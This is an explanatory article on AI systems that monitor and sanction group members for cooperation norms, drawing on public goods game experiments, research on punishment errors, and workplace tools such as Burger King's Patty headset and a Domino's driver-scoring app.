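# AI Systems That Enforce Cooperation Norms in Groups, and the Risk of Overreach

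## What does it mean for an AI system to enforce cooperation?

Many groups depend on contributions that nobody can fully compel. Colleagues cover for someone who is ill, and volunteers in online communities answer strangers' questions and remove spam. Such habits usually rest on a cooperation norm, which is a shared expectation, backed by approval or sanctions, that members will make personal sacrifices for the group's benefit. Groups have mostly enforced these norms themselves, through praise, gossip, scolding and, in extreme cases, expulsion. AI systems can now do part of this work. An AI enforcer is an AI system that observes, judges, scores or sanctions members for keeping or breaking a norm. Some restaurant chains already use systems that do at least some of this.

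Why cooperation should need enforcing at all is easiest to see in a simple experiment that economists have run for decades.

### The public goods game

Each member of a group receives an endowment of points and chooses how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all members, including those who paid in nothing. A member's result is:

earnings = endowment − own contribution + m × total contributions

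Here m is the marginal per capita return, the amount each member gets back from one point in the pot. If the experimenter multiplies the pot by M and the group has N members, then m = M/N. The game is a dilemma when m is below 1, so that each contributor loses by contributing, but m × N is above 1, so that the group as a whole gains.

In a group of four members with 20 points each and m = 0.4, a point in the pot returns 0.4 to the person who gave it and 1.6 to the group as a whole. If all four contribute everything, the pot holds 80 points and each member earns 20 − 20 + 0.4 × 80 = 32. If one member keeps everything while the other three contribute fully, that member earns 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44, and the others each earn 0.4 × 60 = 24.

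| Who contributes all 20 points | Each contributor earns | Each non-contributor earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 32 | – | 128 |
| Three of four | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| One of four | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| Nobody | – | 20 | 80 |

The member who earns 44 is a free-rider, someone who takes a share of the common benefit without contributing. Keeping 20 points leaves a member 12 points better off than contributing them (20 × 0.6), whatever the others do. So a purely self-interested player always keeps everything, and a group of such players ends up with 20 each when they could have had 32.

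The same arithmetic gives rough limits for enforcement. A penalty of more than 12 points that reliably followed free-riding would make full contribution the best choice for the individual as well as the group. If the enforcer catches only half of the free-riders, the penalty has to exceed 24 points. Full cooperation earns this group 48 points more per round than no cooperation (128 against 80), so if monitoring and punishment cost more than that, the members would end up poorer than if they had never cooperated. Researchers therefore distinguish a group's contributions from its efficiency, which is what the group earns after the costs of punishment.

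### Why contributions fall

Real players give more than the selfish prediction at first, then usually give less, moving towards it. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, ran this game (four people, 20 points, m = 0.4) with 140 students in Zurich. In one part, each student filled in a table stating how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. In the other part, they played ten rounds, changing groups each round and guessing each time what the others would give.

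The tables showed that 55% were conditional cooperators, people who give more when others give more. Another 23% were free-riders who entered zero everywhere, 12% raised their contribution along with the others' up to a point and then lowered it, and 10% fitted no pattern. This mix seems fairly general. *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations and also found that conditional cooperation was the main pattern and free-riding was frequent.

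In the ten-round part, contributions started at about 8 points and fell in all six sessions, by roughly 0.6 points a round. Fischbacher and Gächter's simulations attribute the decline mainly to conditional cooperators matching others only partly, although the free-riding minority speeds it up. Averaged over all participants, the tables give a contribution of about 1 point plus 0.425 points for each point that the others give. If everyone follows that average rule and expects others to contribute what they did in the last round, an average of 8 leads to 4.4 in the next round, then 2.8 and 2.1, even without free-riders. The students' actual decline was slower because they only partly adjusted their expectations to what they had just seen.

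An enforcer that looks only at conduct will have trouble telling someone who never meant to contribute from someone who gave up after watching others hold back. By the late rounds most people give little, whatever their motives, so a record of round ten doesn't show the difference.

*Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* argues for a rival account, in which players are mainly self-interested and need time to learn that giving loses money. Early generosity is then mostly noise and confusion. The best evidence for this account may be an experiment in *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, which grouped people with computerised players that contributed at random. The participants still moved towards the money-maximising choice, even though there was nobody in the group whose kindness or selfishness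 they could have been responding to.

Pure learning doesn't easily explain the decline either. Fischbacher and Gächter take this objection from earlier work by the economist James Andreoni, in which contributions jumped back up when the experimenter announced a restart. People who had learned that giving doesn't pay should not start giving again. *Punctuated decline of human cooperation* reports the same fall and recovery outside the laboratory, in group lending, where the stakes are real, and argues that increasingly strategic behaviour can't be the main cause there. Both processes are probably at work, but how much each matters is still disputed. *The stability of conditional cooperation* adds that cooperation in repeated anonymous games declines but rarely disappears altogether.

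The dispute affects what an enforcer should do. If people mostly respond to each other, credible news that others are contributing should help, and only a stubborn minority needs to be penalized. If people mostly learn from their own earnings, such news does little, and only a change in the payoffs will sustain contributions. Even on the first view, news alone looks too weak in this basic version of the game, because people who only partly match others' contributions will give less over time, however well informed they are. Fischbacher and Gächter conclude that cooperation needs further support, such as communication, rewards or punishment.

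### The six steps of enforcement

"Punish the free-riders" sounds like one action, but it bundles several jobs that a group can hand to a machine separately.

| Step | What a human group does | What an AI system can take over |
|---|---|---|
| Observing conduct | Members notice who helps and who is missing | Constant capture of location, speech, keystrokes or output |
| Judging it against a norm | Members argue over whether an act broke the norm and whether there was an excuse | Comparing the data with a rule, a threshold or a learned pattern |
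| Recording a score | Members remember, or keep a rota or ledger | A running number for every member, which does not fade |
| Showing the score to others | Gossip, praise, a notice on the wall | Dashboards, leaderboards, alerts to a manager |
| Applying a sanction | Scolding, withheld favours, fines, expulsion | Docked points, worse shifts, a locked account |
| Hearing an appeal | The accused member explains and others reconsider | Taking the complaint, gathering the records, judging again |

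Machines have gained the most in observation, and can now keep track of more than any foreman could. WFTV's *Your boss is watching you* (2026), a report on workplace surveillance, lists what employers can now track: workers' locations, the length and content of their phone calls, their keystrokes per minute, and the tone and pitch of their conversations with customers.

A single product can cover the six steps unevenly, as Burger King's test of a voice assistant named Patty shows. Patty runs on OpenAI's technology and speaks to restaurant staff through their headsets. Durbin (2026) reported in *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets* that the test includes 500 US restaurants. Patty answers questions about recipes and warns managers when the drink machine runs low. It can also track when employees say "welcome", "please" and "thank you", and share that with managers.

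So Patty observes continuously but judges crudely. The norm is friendliness, but Patty checks only whether certain words occur, so a bored "thank you" passes while a warm greeting in other words may not. A shift leader at the counter would be unlikely to make that mistake but can't listen to every order.

Patty counts the same words in both published accounts, but the accounts differ on whether the count is tied to individual workers. Burger King told the Associated Press that the feature is a coaching tool and "not about scoring individuals or enforcing scripts". Entrepreneur's *Fast Food Giant Is Using AI* describes it as scoring workers on friendliness. Burger King is better placed to know how its restaurants use the data today, but a count from a headset that one employee wears is easy to turn into a personal score. The company's assurance is therefore best read as a statement of policy,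 which it could change without new hardware.

Managers see the results and decide whether to praise or reprimand anyone. The last step is appeal, and Durbin describes no procedure by which a cashier could dispute a missed "please". Appeals are easy to leave out because the other five steps work without them. In a group of people who know each other, the accused member can answer back in person, which serves as a crude appeal. With a machine, somebody has to build a channel for appeals and give a person or another system the authority to reverse the result.

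### Informing, recommending and sanctioning

An AI enforcer's power depends mostly on what happens after it judges behavior. An AI that informs reports what it observed, perhaps with a score, and people decide what it means and whether to act. An AI that recommends also proposes a response, such as a warning or a bonus, which a person can accept or refuse. An AI that sanctions by itself carries out the response without a human decision.

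Patty, as Burger King describes it, only provides information, but a tool from US politics also made recommendations. Mesa (2026), relaying reporting by the Washington Sun in *Democrats' AI Dilemma*, writes that a staffer for the House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries built a tool that went through 114,647 social media posts in about six weeks, mostly from House lawmakers and journalists. It logged which members of the party defended Jeffries against attacks, in effect recording who had kept a norm of loyalty. It also drafted lines for Jeffries and suggested positions. Mesa does not report that it recommended which members to reward or punish, though the log could have been used for that too. According to his office, Jeffries was unaware of the tool and did not use its output.

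The boundary between recommending and sanctioning is less firm than the definitions suggest. *AI Is Monitoring and Scoring Fast-Food Workers' Every Move* (Waite, 2026) gives the account of Corrin Kearney, a Domino's driver in Texas whose store uses an app that scores each delivery trip from 0 to 100. Kearney says managers write up drivers who fall below 85, and those drivers eventually lose access to the Domino's system. As a driver captain, Kearney has to write up colleagues despite thinking that some of the app's scores are unfair, for instance when it deducts points for braking hard to avoid a collision. This is one worker's testimony, and neither Domino's nor the app's maker responded to Waite's requests for comment. If Kearney's account is accurate, a person applies the penalty but has little room to refuse, so the arrangement is much closer to automatic sanctioning than to advice. Other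 systems can be judged by whether the person applying the penalty can refuse, has the information to do so, and sometimes does.

### Overreach, and what the game leaves out

Overreach is enforcement that covers more conduct or more settings, is harsher, or lasts longer than the group's shared interest justifies. A headset that counted how often cashiers said "thank you" in the break room would overreach in setting, and one that penalized a cashier for a rude afternoon two years earlier would overreach in duration, even if every count was correct.

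We can't learn much about overreach from the public goods game, because its design removes most of the occasions for it. The software records each contribution exactly, so observing members takes no effort and produces no errors. Everyone contributes in the same currency, whereas a real colleague may skip the cleaning to train a newcomer. Everyone also starts with the same endowment, so a low contribution never means that a member had little to give. The consequences are small and short-lived. Fischbacher and Gächter's students sat in anonymous cubicles for about 90 minutes and left with roughly $30 on average, and no record followed them out.

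In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) restored some of the missing features, varying 14 at once across 360 versions of the game with 7,100 participants. Groups had between 2 and 20 members and played between 1 and 30 rounds. Some could chat, some could see each other's earnings, and in some the points started out in the pot, so that free-riding meant taking them out. These details seem to matter a great deal. In the first wave of games without punishment, members contributed 73% of their endowment on average, while the Zurich students started at around 40% and then declined. The participants also differed, so the rules of the game can't explain the whole difference. The power to punish left groups richer in some versions and poorer in others.

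None of the 14 features gives members unequal means, a way to leave the group, or a say in the norm, and none changes who owns the pot. In the game, every member gets an equal share of what the others put in, so a penalty for free-riding protects everyone who contributed. A cashier's courtesy, by contrast, mostly benefits the restaurant's owner, the company that also sets the norm and runs the enforcer. This makes it much harder to say what the group's shared interest is, and therefore where overreach begins.

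## When does punishment by group members help?

In peer punishment, group members pay to reduce another member's earnings. Experimenters usually add it as a second stage, in which everyone sees what the others contributed and can then spend points on deductions. In a common version, each point spent takes three points from the target.

In the earlier group of four with one free-rider, a deduction of 12 points cancels the free-rider's gain from keeping the endowment, and at 1:3 it costs the punishers 4 points. Nobody receives the 12 or the 4, so the group's total for the round drops by 16 points, from 116 to 100. If the free-rider contributes fully from then on, the group earns 128 a round instead of 116, which makes up for the loss by the second round. If the free-rider goes back to keeping everything or the game ends before then, the group earns less than it would have without punishing.

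Each individual member, however, has a reason to leave the punishing to somebody else. Someone who pays the 4 points alone gets back 8 (0.4 × 20) in every later round in which the target contributes, but the other two contributors also get 8 each without paying. If the experimenter reshuffles the groups after every round, the punisher can expect nothing back. Purely self-interested players would then never punish, and since everyone would know this, the threat of punishment wouldn't raise contributions either.

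### The early experiments

Real people punish anyway. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999), 112 students played the four-person game for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Some groups kept the same members, while others changed members every round. Unlike in the 1:3 version, each punishment point removed 10% of the target's earnings for that round, and the cost to the punisher rose from 1 token for one point to 30 tokens for ten.

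| Average contribution out of 20 | No punishment, all rounds | Punishment, all rounds | No punishment, last round | Punishment, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that stayed together | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| Groups reshuffled every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Students were willing to pay to punish people they would almost certainly never meet again, and they behaved much the same in extra sessions that ruled out any second meeting. Most of the punishment fell on members who contributed less than the others, and it got heavier the further their contributions were below the average. In the groups that stayed together, 89% of the sanctions against people who had held something back led to a higher contribution in the next round, by 4.6 tokens on average.

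The threat of punishment seems to explain part of the rise in contributions, which jumped in the round when punishment became possible, before anyone had used it. Fehr and Gächter think anger makes the threat believable. They asked 33 other people to imagine meeting someone who gave 2 francs when they had given 16, and the median anger was 6 on a scale of 1 to 7. These are hypothetical answers from a small sample, but they fit with people punishing even when they gain nothing from it.

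In round one, groups with punishment earned roughly 40% less than groups without it. Stable groups with punishment were ahead by round four, but reshuffled ones needed nine rounds. By the last round, the advantage was about 20% for stable groups and 10% for reshuffled ones.

### Short games and long ones

If punishment reduces earnings most at the start and raises them later, a ten-round experiment may stop too early to show the benefit. Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton tested this in 2008 with 207 people in groups of three. According to *Why punishment is worth it in the end* (Yong, 2008), players knew their group would stay together for either 10 or 50 rounds, each token in the pot returned half a token to every member, and each token spent on punishment took three from the target.

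Punishment raised contributions in both games, but it raised earnings only in the longer one. In the ten-round game, it raised contributions by about 3.6 tokens a round and lowered earnings by 4.7. In the fifty-round game, it raised contributions by 9.6 tokens a round and earnings by about 3.

More time to recover the early costs only partly explains the difference. Players who knew they had 50 rounds ahead also contributed more in the first ten rounds and punished more lightly than players in the short game. Gächter's explanation, quoted in Bryner's *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests*, is that free-riders learn that punishers exist, and then "punishment just works as a threat". Average earnings dropped sharply in round 50, when players had no future rounds to protect.

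Punishment therefore looks more promising for groups that will stay together for a long time, such as a stable work team. In a warehouse that replaces much of its staff every season, members may repeatedly go through the early losses and leave before the benefits arrive.

### Punishing the people who contribute

So far the punishers have mostly punished the right people. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) is the largest test of whether they do so everywhere. It adapted a 2002 design by Fehr and Gächter and used the same numbers as the worked example, including the 1:3 ratio. In 16 cities, 1,120 undergraduates played in groups that stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without.

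In every city, some students paid to punish members who had contributed as much as they had, or more. This antisocial punishment varied far more between cities than the punishment of free-riders did. In some cities, students punished generous members as harshly as they punished free-riders.

| City | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
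| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

In five of the 16 cities, punishment made no statistically significant difference to contributions. The more antisocial punishment a city had, the less its students contributed when they could punish (a rank correlation of −0.90).

A possible reason is that a penalty changes behavior only through the difference between what free-riders and contributors can expect to lose. If contributors expect to lose nothing, a deduction of more than 12 points is enough to make contributing pay. If they lose 6 points on average, free-riders have to lose more than 18. A monitoring system that wrongly flags contributors weakens incentives in the same way. Consistent with this explanation, low contributors reacted less to being punished in cities where antisocial punishment was common,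 although this may also be because they felt less ashamed.

Revenge is probably the main motive for antisocial punishment. In most of the cities, people who had lost points to punishment in one round spent more on antisocial punishment in the next. They couldn't see who had punished them, but the high contributors were the obvious suspects. Herrmann and co-authors also consider a taste for dominance, dislike of do-gooders who make others look bad, and a wish to punish anyone who deviates from the group in either direction.

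They then compared the results with two measures for each country. One, from the World Values Survey, is how strongly people condemn tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. The other is the strength of the rule of law, including the quality of police and courts. Antisocial punishment was heavier in countries where either condemnation of cheating or the rule of law was weak. Students also punished free-riders harder in countries where people condemned cheating more strongly, but the rule of law made no clear difference to how hard they punished free-riders.

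This evidence can't establish that civic norms or good courts cause the difference, because the 16 cities differ in many other ways and each sample had only about 70 students. There is better evidence that antisocial punishment does damage, since groups with more of it contributed less than other groups in the same city, even after accounting for what they gave in round one. Whatever causes the difference between cities, a company that gave the same peer-sanctioning tool to offices in Boston and Athens should not expect the same result from both.

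### Retaliation

The standard experimental design makes revenge difficult because punishers stay anonymous, each round has only one punishment stage, and in many versions the members' labels change between rounds. Colleagues, by contrast, usually know who complained about them and can retaliate for years.

*In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) tested what happens when people can retaliate. In the experiment, 120 students in Melbourne played 30 rounds in fixed groups of four, with ten groups in each of three conditions. One condition had no punishment, and another had the usual single stage of anonymous punishment. In the third, members kept permanent labels, saw who had punished whom, and could keep punishing as long as someone was willing and able to pay for it.

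| | No punishment | One anonymous stage | Open-ended, with retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution, all rounds | 5.2 | 13.5 | 12.6 |
| Earnings per round, rounds 16–30 | 22.7 | 27.7 | 24.3 |
| Punishment points, rounds 16–30 | – | 0.29 | 0.80 |

When there was only one anonymous punishment stage, punishment again raised the group's earnings in the long run. When members could retaliate, contributions were about as high, but the group's earnings were not significantly better than without punishment, even late in the game. Members kept paying to punish each other, whereas punishment had mostly become unnecessary in the anonymous version.

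Two feuding groups account for most of the late punishment, and with ten groups per condition, the difference in earnings between the two kinds of punishment isn't itself significant. The experiment therefore gives no reason to count on a gain when people can retaliate, but it doesn't prove that retaliation always removes the gain. Engelmann and Nikiforakis suggest that retaliation may explain why real groups so often leave punishment to a few people, such as the police or a head of department. They also expect peer punishment to work better where members can talk or adopt common rules, for instance by vote.

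Handing punishment to a machine would be another form of delegation. If an app docks a cashier's pay, the cashier can't retaliate against it. That may be an advantage, provided the cashier doesn't blame the colleague who supplied the data.

### 360 versions of the game

So punishment helps in long games, fails in some cities, and may stop being worthwhile when people can retaliate. Each study changed only one or two features, so it is hard to tell which features matter most or what happens when several change together. More than 2,500 papers have dealt with punishment in these games, according to MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026), the press release for the 360-version experiment published in *Science*.

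Alsobay and colleagues designed that experiment to answer both questions. They ran each version with and without punishment and kept everything else the same. Besides the features already mentioned, they varied the return on contributions (from 0.06 to 0.7), how much a member spent to punish someone, how much the punished member lost, whether members could reward each other, and whether they could contribute part of their endowment or had to contribute all or nothing.

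The work had two waves. The first was designed for breadth, with one group playing each of 320 conditions spread evenly over the possible combinations. One group's result is weak evidence about its own condition, but the results together can reveal patterns across conditions. The second wave tested those patterns on 20 new, randomly chosen settings that the researchers had registered in advance. Between 8 and 12 groups played each setting with punishment, and about as many played it without.

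To compare such different games, the researchers needed a measure of success that didn't depend on how generous the pot was. If the pot doubles contributions, a group that contributes nothing still earns half of what it could have earned, whereas if the pot quadruples them, the same behavior earns a quarter. Their normalized efficiency puts every group on a common scale:

normalized efficiency = (actual earnings − earnings if nobody contributes) ÷ (earnings if everybody contributes − earnings if nobody contributes)

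In the group of four, the bottom of the scale is 80 points and the top is 128.

| One round in the group of four | Share of endowments contributed | Group earns | Normalized efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody contributes | 100% | 128 | 1.00 |
| One free-rider, nobody punishes | 75% | 116 | 0.75 |
| One free-rider, who loses 12 points | 75% | 100 | 0.42 |
| Nobody contributes or punishes | 0% | 80 | 0.00 |
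| Nobody contributes, one member loses 12 points | 0% | 64 | −0.33 |

The second and third rows have identical contributions, so they would score the same on a count of contributions. Rewards can push efficiency above 1. In one game, 15 players agreed in the chat to spend all their coins rewarding each other and reached an efficiency of 27. The researchers excluded that game, but it illustrates how quickly a group can find a way to earn an incentive without serving its purpose.

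In the first wave, punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of the endowment and lowered normalized efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63. In the second, contributions rose from 74% to 82% and efficiency fell from 0.72 to 0.68, a decline just short of conventional statistical significance. The evidence that punishment raises contributions is therefore strong. Punishment probably also lowers welfare on average, but by less than the first-wave estimate.

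The averages hide large differences between settings, with reported effects ranging from a 43% improvement in efficiency to a 44% reduction. The 43% comes from the first wave, where each version had only one group, so the researchers had to combine the versions into 20 clusters. In the second wave, efficiency rose by 29% in the best setting (from 0.63 to 0.81) and fell by 44% in the worst (from 0.72 to 0.40). Even these figures probably exaggerate the true range, since the most extreme of 20 noisy estimates tend to be extreme partly by luck. The researchers estimate that a little over a third of the variation between settings reflects real differences and the rest is sampling error. The real differences are still large enough that it makes little sense to ask whether punishment works without specifying the setting.

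### What predicts the outcome

The researchers next tried to predict how efficient a group would be with punishment, given the rules of its game and how efficient such groups were without punishment. Their best model was an elastic net, a form of linear regression that includes every pair of features and shrinks the weights of those that add little. They fitted it on the first wave and tested it on the new settings in the second, where it explained 53% of the variation and had about a third less error than always predicting the first-wave average.

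To rank the features, they shuffled one at a time among the 20 new settings and measured how much worse the predictions became.

| Feature | Increase in error when shuffled | Effect on efficiency with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Members can chat | 60% | Raises it |
| Points start in the pot instead of in private accounts | 18% | Depends on other rules |
| Number of rounds | 11.5% | Depends on other rules |
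| Members can reward each other | 4.6% | Raises it |
| Damage per coin spent on punishing | About zero | No clear effect |

All-or-nothing contributions and the visibility of other members' earnings also ranked high, and their effects also depended on the other rules, but communication ranked far above everything else. Chat is known to help groups cooperate without any punishment, but the model already accounted for each game's efficiency without punishment, so chat appears to make punishment work better as well. Alsobay and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that members who can talk agree on what they expect and avoid having several people punish one offender while nobody punishes another.

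Simple rules of thumb are unreliable because these factors interact. Longer games made punishment more effective only when members could chat, and less so when they could see each other's earnings. Starting the points in the pot helped if members could take out any amount, but hurt if they had to take all or nothing. Visible earnings reduced that benefit and increased that harm.

The result for game length doesn't fit easily with the Melbourne experiment, where punishment paid off within 30 rounds although the students were not allowed to talk. One possible reason is that the Melbourne students had more room to improve. Without punishment, they contributed only about a quarter of their endowment, whereas the online players contributed nearly three quarters. When most people already cooperate, punishment can add little but still costs as much each time. The researchers didn't test this explanation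 either, and the two experiments differ in other ways.

The near-zero result for the force of punishment is also surprising, given how much the price of punishment matters in the arithmetic. The researchers acknowledge that their model may have picked up quirks of the first wave. Ambrus and Greiner (2011) found that harsher punishment did raise both contributions and net earnings when monitoring was accurate, but that ordinary punishment lowered earnings even in the long run when monitoring was inaccurate. Communication's lead looks secure, but the ranking rests on only 20 settings, so the order below it could easily change.

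### The contest with human forecasters

The researchers gave the same 20 prediction problems to 53 academics and 500 laypeople. Each group's average forecasts were barely better than always guessing the first-wave average, explaining 2% of the variation for the academics and 5% for the laypeople. No individual in either group beat the model.

The contest was less one-sided than this sounds. On the measure for comparing individuals, where lower is better, the best layperson scored −0.334 and the model −0.336, although with so many entrants someone was likely to do well by chance. The researchers managed to invite 71 authors of public goods papers, but only six of the academics who took part came from that group. The academics were unpaid and spent a median of 29 seconds on each prediction. The model had also learned from 150 pairs of games whose results the forecasters had never seen.

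The model outperformed quick intuition, though careful experts with the same data might well have matched it. Managers often have only quick intuition when deciding whether to switch on a sanctioning feature, and it seems nearly useless for that decision. The model can't replace it, because the model covers only these games. Abdullah Almaatouq, who co-wrote the study, warns in the MIT Sloan release of "a large gap between these stylized games and real-world settings" and advises policymakers to run such an experiment in their own setting.

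### Judging an enforcer by compliance

Compliance is the easiest thing for an AI enforcer to report, because the system already records it. A compliance dashboard built on data from the first wave would have shown contributions up by seven percentage points. Its owner would have called the system a success, even though the groups were on average 11% less efficient. In Melbourne, such a dashboard would have shown little difference between groups that could retaliate and groups that couldn't.

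Automation could cut the punishers' 4-point loss to almost nothing, if the machine's own running costs are low. The target would still lose 12 points, three quarters of the original damage, so the group in the example would end the round at 104 instead of 100, with a normalized efficiency of 0.50 instead of 0.42. An enforcer that loses nothing by punishing also has one less reason to do it sparingly.

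Outside the laboratory, someone often receives the money that is deducted. If an employer docks a worker's pay, the employer keeps the money, so a calculation that includes the employer will show no loss. The workers as a group still lose as much as if the money had been destroyed. Anyone who reports an enforcer's efficiency therefore has to say whose earnings count.

A fair trial would compare members' earnings, after all sanctions, with those of similar groups that have no enforcer. A before-and-after comparison would mislead because contributions tend to fall over time without enforcement, so a system that held them steady would appear to have no effect. The trial would also have to run past the costly early period, for about as long as members normally stay. Even then, earnings don't reflect the humiliation of an undeserved penalty, and they can be high while the enforcer upholds a norm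 that harms people outside the group.

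## What happens when the enforcer makes mistakes?

In most experiments so far, the punishers knew exactly what everyone had contributed, but enforcers outside the laboratory often don't. If Kearney is right about the Domino's app, it deducts points from drivers who brake hard to avoid a collision, and so records good driving as bad. This would be a false positive, in which the enforcer flags a contributor as a free-rider. In a false negative, the enforcer fails to flag a free-rider. Both errors make contributing less worthwhile, by an amount we can calculate with simple algebra.

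### How large a fine still deters?

Suppose a norm asks each member of a group to contribute c points, and an automatic enforcer imposes a fine of F points on each member it flags. The enforcer wrongly flags a share α of contributors and misses a share β of free-riders.

A contributor gives up c and gets m × c back from the pot, so contributing costs (1 − m)c, plus an average of αF in wrongful fines. A free-rider loses (1 − β)F on average. A self-interested member who cares only about average earnings will therefore contribute if

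(1 − β)F ≥ (1 − m)c + αF

and the smallest fine that achieves this is

F = (1 − m)c / (1 − α − β)

With m = 0.4 and c = 20, the top of the fraction is the familiar 12 points.

| False-positive and false-negative rates (each) | Fine needed | Average wrongful fines per contributor, per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 0 |
| 5% | 13.3 | 0.7 |
| 10% | 15 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 20 | 4 |
| 33.3% | 36 | 12 |
| 50% | No fine is enough | – |

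Cooperation earns each member of the four-person group 32 points a round instead of 20. At an error rate of one third, wrongful fines cancel this 12-point gain, so the group does no better than it would without an enforcer. At an error rate of one half, the enforcer is as likely to flag contributors as free-riders, so the fine gives nobody a reason to contribute.

This assumes that the fines are destroyed. If the enforcer divides each fine among the other members, the incentive to contribute stays the same and the group loses nothing overall. But a contributor fined by mistake still ends the round with a loss, since the fine of 36 points is more than the 32 they earn.

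In the formula, the two errors weaken deterrence equally, but they affect earnings differently. An enforcer that misses half of the free-riders but never flags a contributor needs a fine of 24 points, and contributors lose nothing. An enforcer that catches every free-rider but also flags half of the contributors needs the same fine, and each contributor loses an average of 12 points a round.

### Testing automatic fines

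*Judicial Error and Cooperation* (Markussen, Putterman and Tyran, 2014) tested this with 390 economics students in Copenhagen, who played in groups of five. Each point a member contributed returned 0.3 points to everyone in the group (m = 0.3), so a member gained 14 points by keeping all 20 instead of contributing them. The software then fined members either 60% or 80% of what they kept. For someone who kept everything, the lower fine was 12 points, too little to deter a selfish player, and the higher fine was 16, which was enough. The researchers later added errors with a probability of 25% or 50%. In one condition, the errors imposed the full fine on members regardless of what they had contributed, and in the other, the errors let members off.

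Without errors, the higher fine raised average contributions from 24% of the endowment to 86%. Errors cut contributions by 23% to 42%, depending on the condition. Wrongful fines reduced contributions about as much as missed fines did, except at the high fine and a 50% error rate, when wrongful fines had a significantly larger effect.

The students responded less sharply than the formula suggests. The lower fine roughly doubled contributions even though it never made contributing profitable, and errors weakened that effect too. The formula is therefore better read as a guide to the strength of the incentive than as a threshold at which everyone changes their behavior.

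In seven of the eight combinations of fine, error type and error rate, the students earned less than in the opening round without fines. This comparison makes the fines look somewhat worse than they were, because contributions usually fall after the first round. Even so, error rates of 25% removed most of the case for an enforcer that worked well without errors.

Some experiments find one of the two errors more harmful than the other. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) explain that standard economic theory predicts equal harm, but in their own experiment on stealing, wrongful punishment undermined good behavior slightly more. The Copenhagen students also preferred letting free-riders escape to fining contributors. With the higher fine and a 25% error rate, they would pay about 4.6 points to avoid wrongful fines that cost 4 points on average. With a 50% error rate, they would pay 5.5 points to avoid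 an average loss of 8. So they disliked wrongful fines, but overall not by more than the money they stood to lose.

### People punish on bad evidence

Human punishers, unlike the software in Copenhagen, can hold back when they aren't sure. Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni expected this in *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*. They ran the standard four-person game for ten rounds with 192 people in Bonn, and varied how often the screen showed a random number instead of another member's true contribution. Everyone knew how often this happened.

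| | Always accurate | 90% accurate | 50% accurate | 50% accurate, no punishment allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of opportunities in which members punished | 12.8% | 17.5% | 25.2% | – |
| Average contribution out of 20 | 16.8 | 16.4 | 11.3 | 8.8 |
| Share of the possible gain achieved, rounds 6–10 | 69% | 44% | 8% | 34% |

Members punished about twice as often when half of the signals were wrong as when all of them were right. They made each punishment slightly lighter, at 1.8 points instead of 2.2, but that didn't make up for the greater number. Groups with the worst information would have been much better off if nobody had been able to punish.

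The 90% column is more relevant to a well-built AI system. Groups in this condition contributed almost as much as groups with perfect information, so a compliance dashboard would have shown nothing wrong. Yet in the second half of the game they earned significantly less (at the 10% level) than groups with perfect information, and not significantly more than groups that couldn't punish.

Grechenig and colleagues conclude that groups should impose the full sanction when the evidence is good enough and otherwise impose none. The formula supports their view, because the fine needed to deter free-riding grows as the evidence gets worse. A light fine on weak evidence still hurts contributors and barely changes what free-riders do.

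### The U-shape

If weak evidence calls for larger penalties, harsher punishment should work better when monitoring is unreliable. Ambrus and Greiner tested this in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, where 339 students in Sydney played 50 rounds in groups of three, with m = 0.5. In each round, each student contributed either all 20 points or none. In half of the conditions, a contribution had a 10% chance of appearing on the group's public record as no contribution. A failure to contribute was always recorded correctly.

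Some groups couldn't punish. Others had ordinary punishment at the usual 1:3 ratio, up to what the target had earned in that round. A third set had strong punishment, at a 1:6 ratio with no limit.

| Average earnings per round | No punishment | Ordinary | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate record | 22.8 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| 10% false positives | 22.0 | 19.1 | 23.5 |

With false positives, earnings formed a U as punishment became more severe, instead of rising. Ordinary punishment lowered earnings compared with no punishment, and strong punishment did little more than make up for that loss. The drop is less certain than the recovery, because it is significant in a regression that uses every round but not in a simpler comparison of group averages.

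The size of the penalties helps explain this pattern. A member who kept the 20 points instead of contributing them gained 10 points before any penalty. In the groups with false positives, members whose record showed no contribution lost about 7 points on average under ordinary punishment and about 10 under strong punishment. Ordinary punishment therefore used up many points but was too weak to make free-riding unprofitable. Strong punishment came closer, and members contributed 16 points on average instead of 9.6, which left fewer people to punish.

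Contributors who lost points to punishment were less likely to contribute in the next round. The effect was weaker among those whose record had been wrong, perhaps because they had a harmless explanation for the punishment, but it was still present. A false positive can therefore cause a contributor to start free-riding, which the enforcer will then correctly flag.

The U-shape is a poor argument for severe penalties. The best result with a faulty record, 23.5, was barely above the 22.8 that groups earned with an accurate record and no punishment. That result also came from an experiment in which the worst outcome was leaving with only the show-up fee. If a penalty severe enough to work means losing a job, it does much more harm to a contributor who is punished by mistake.

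Errors can also occur after the judgment, when someone carries out the sanction. Salahshour, Oberhauser and Smerlak (2022), in *The cost of noise*, made punishment unpredictable and found that the gains fell by 45%, while antisocial punishment increased. Even an accurate judge is therefore of limited use if the penalties vary at random.

### Would a single punisher do better?

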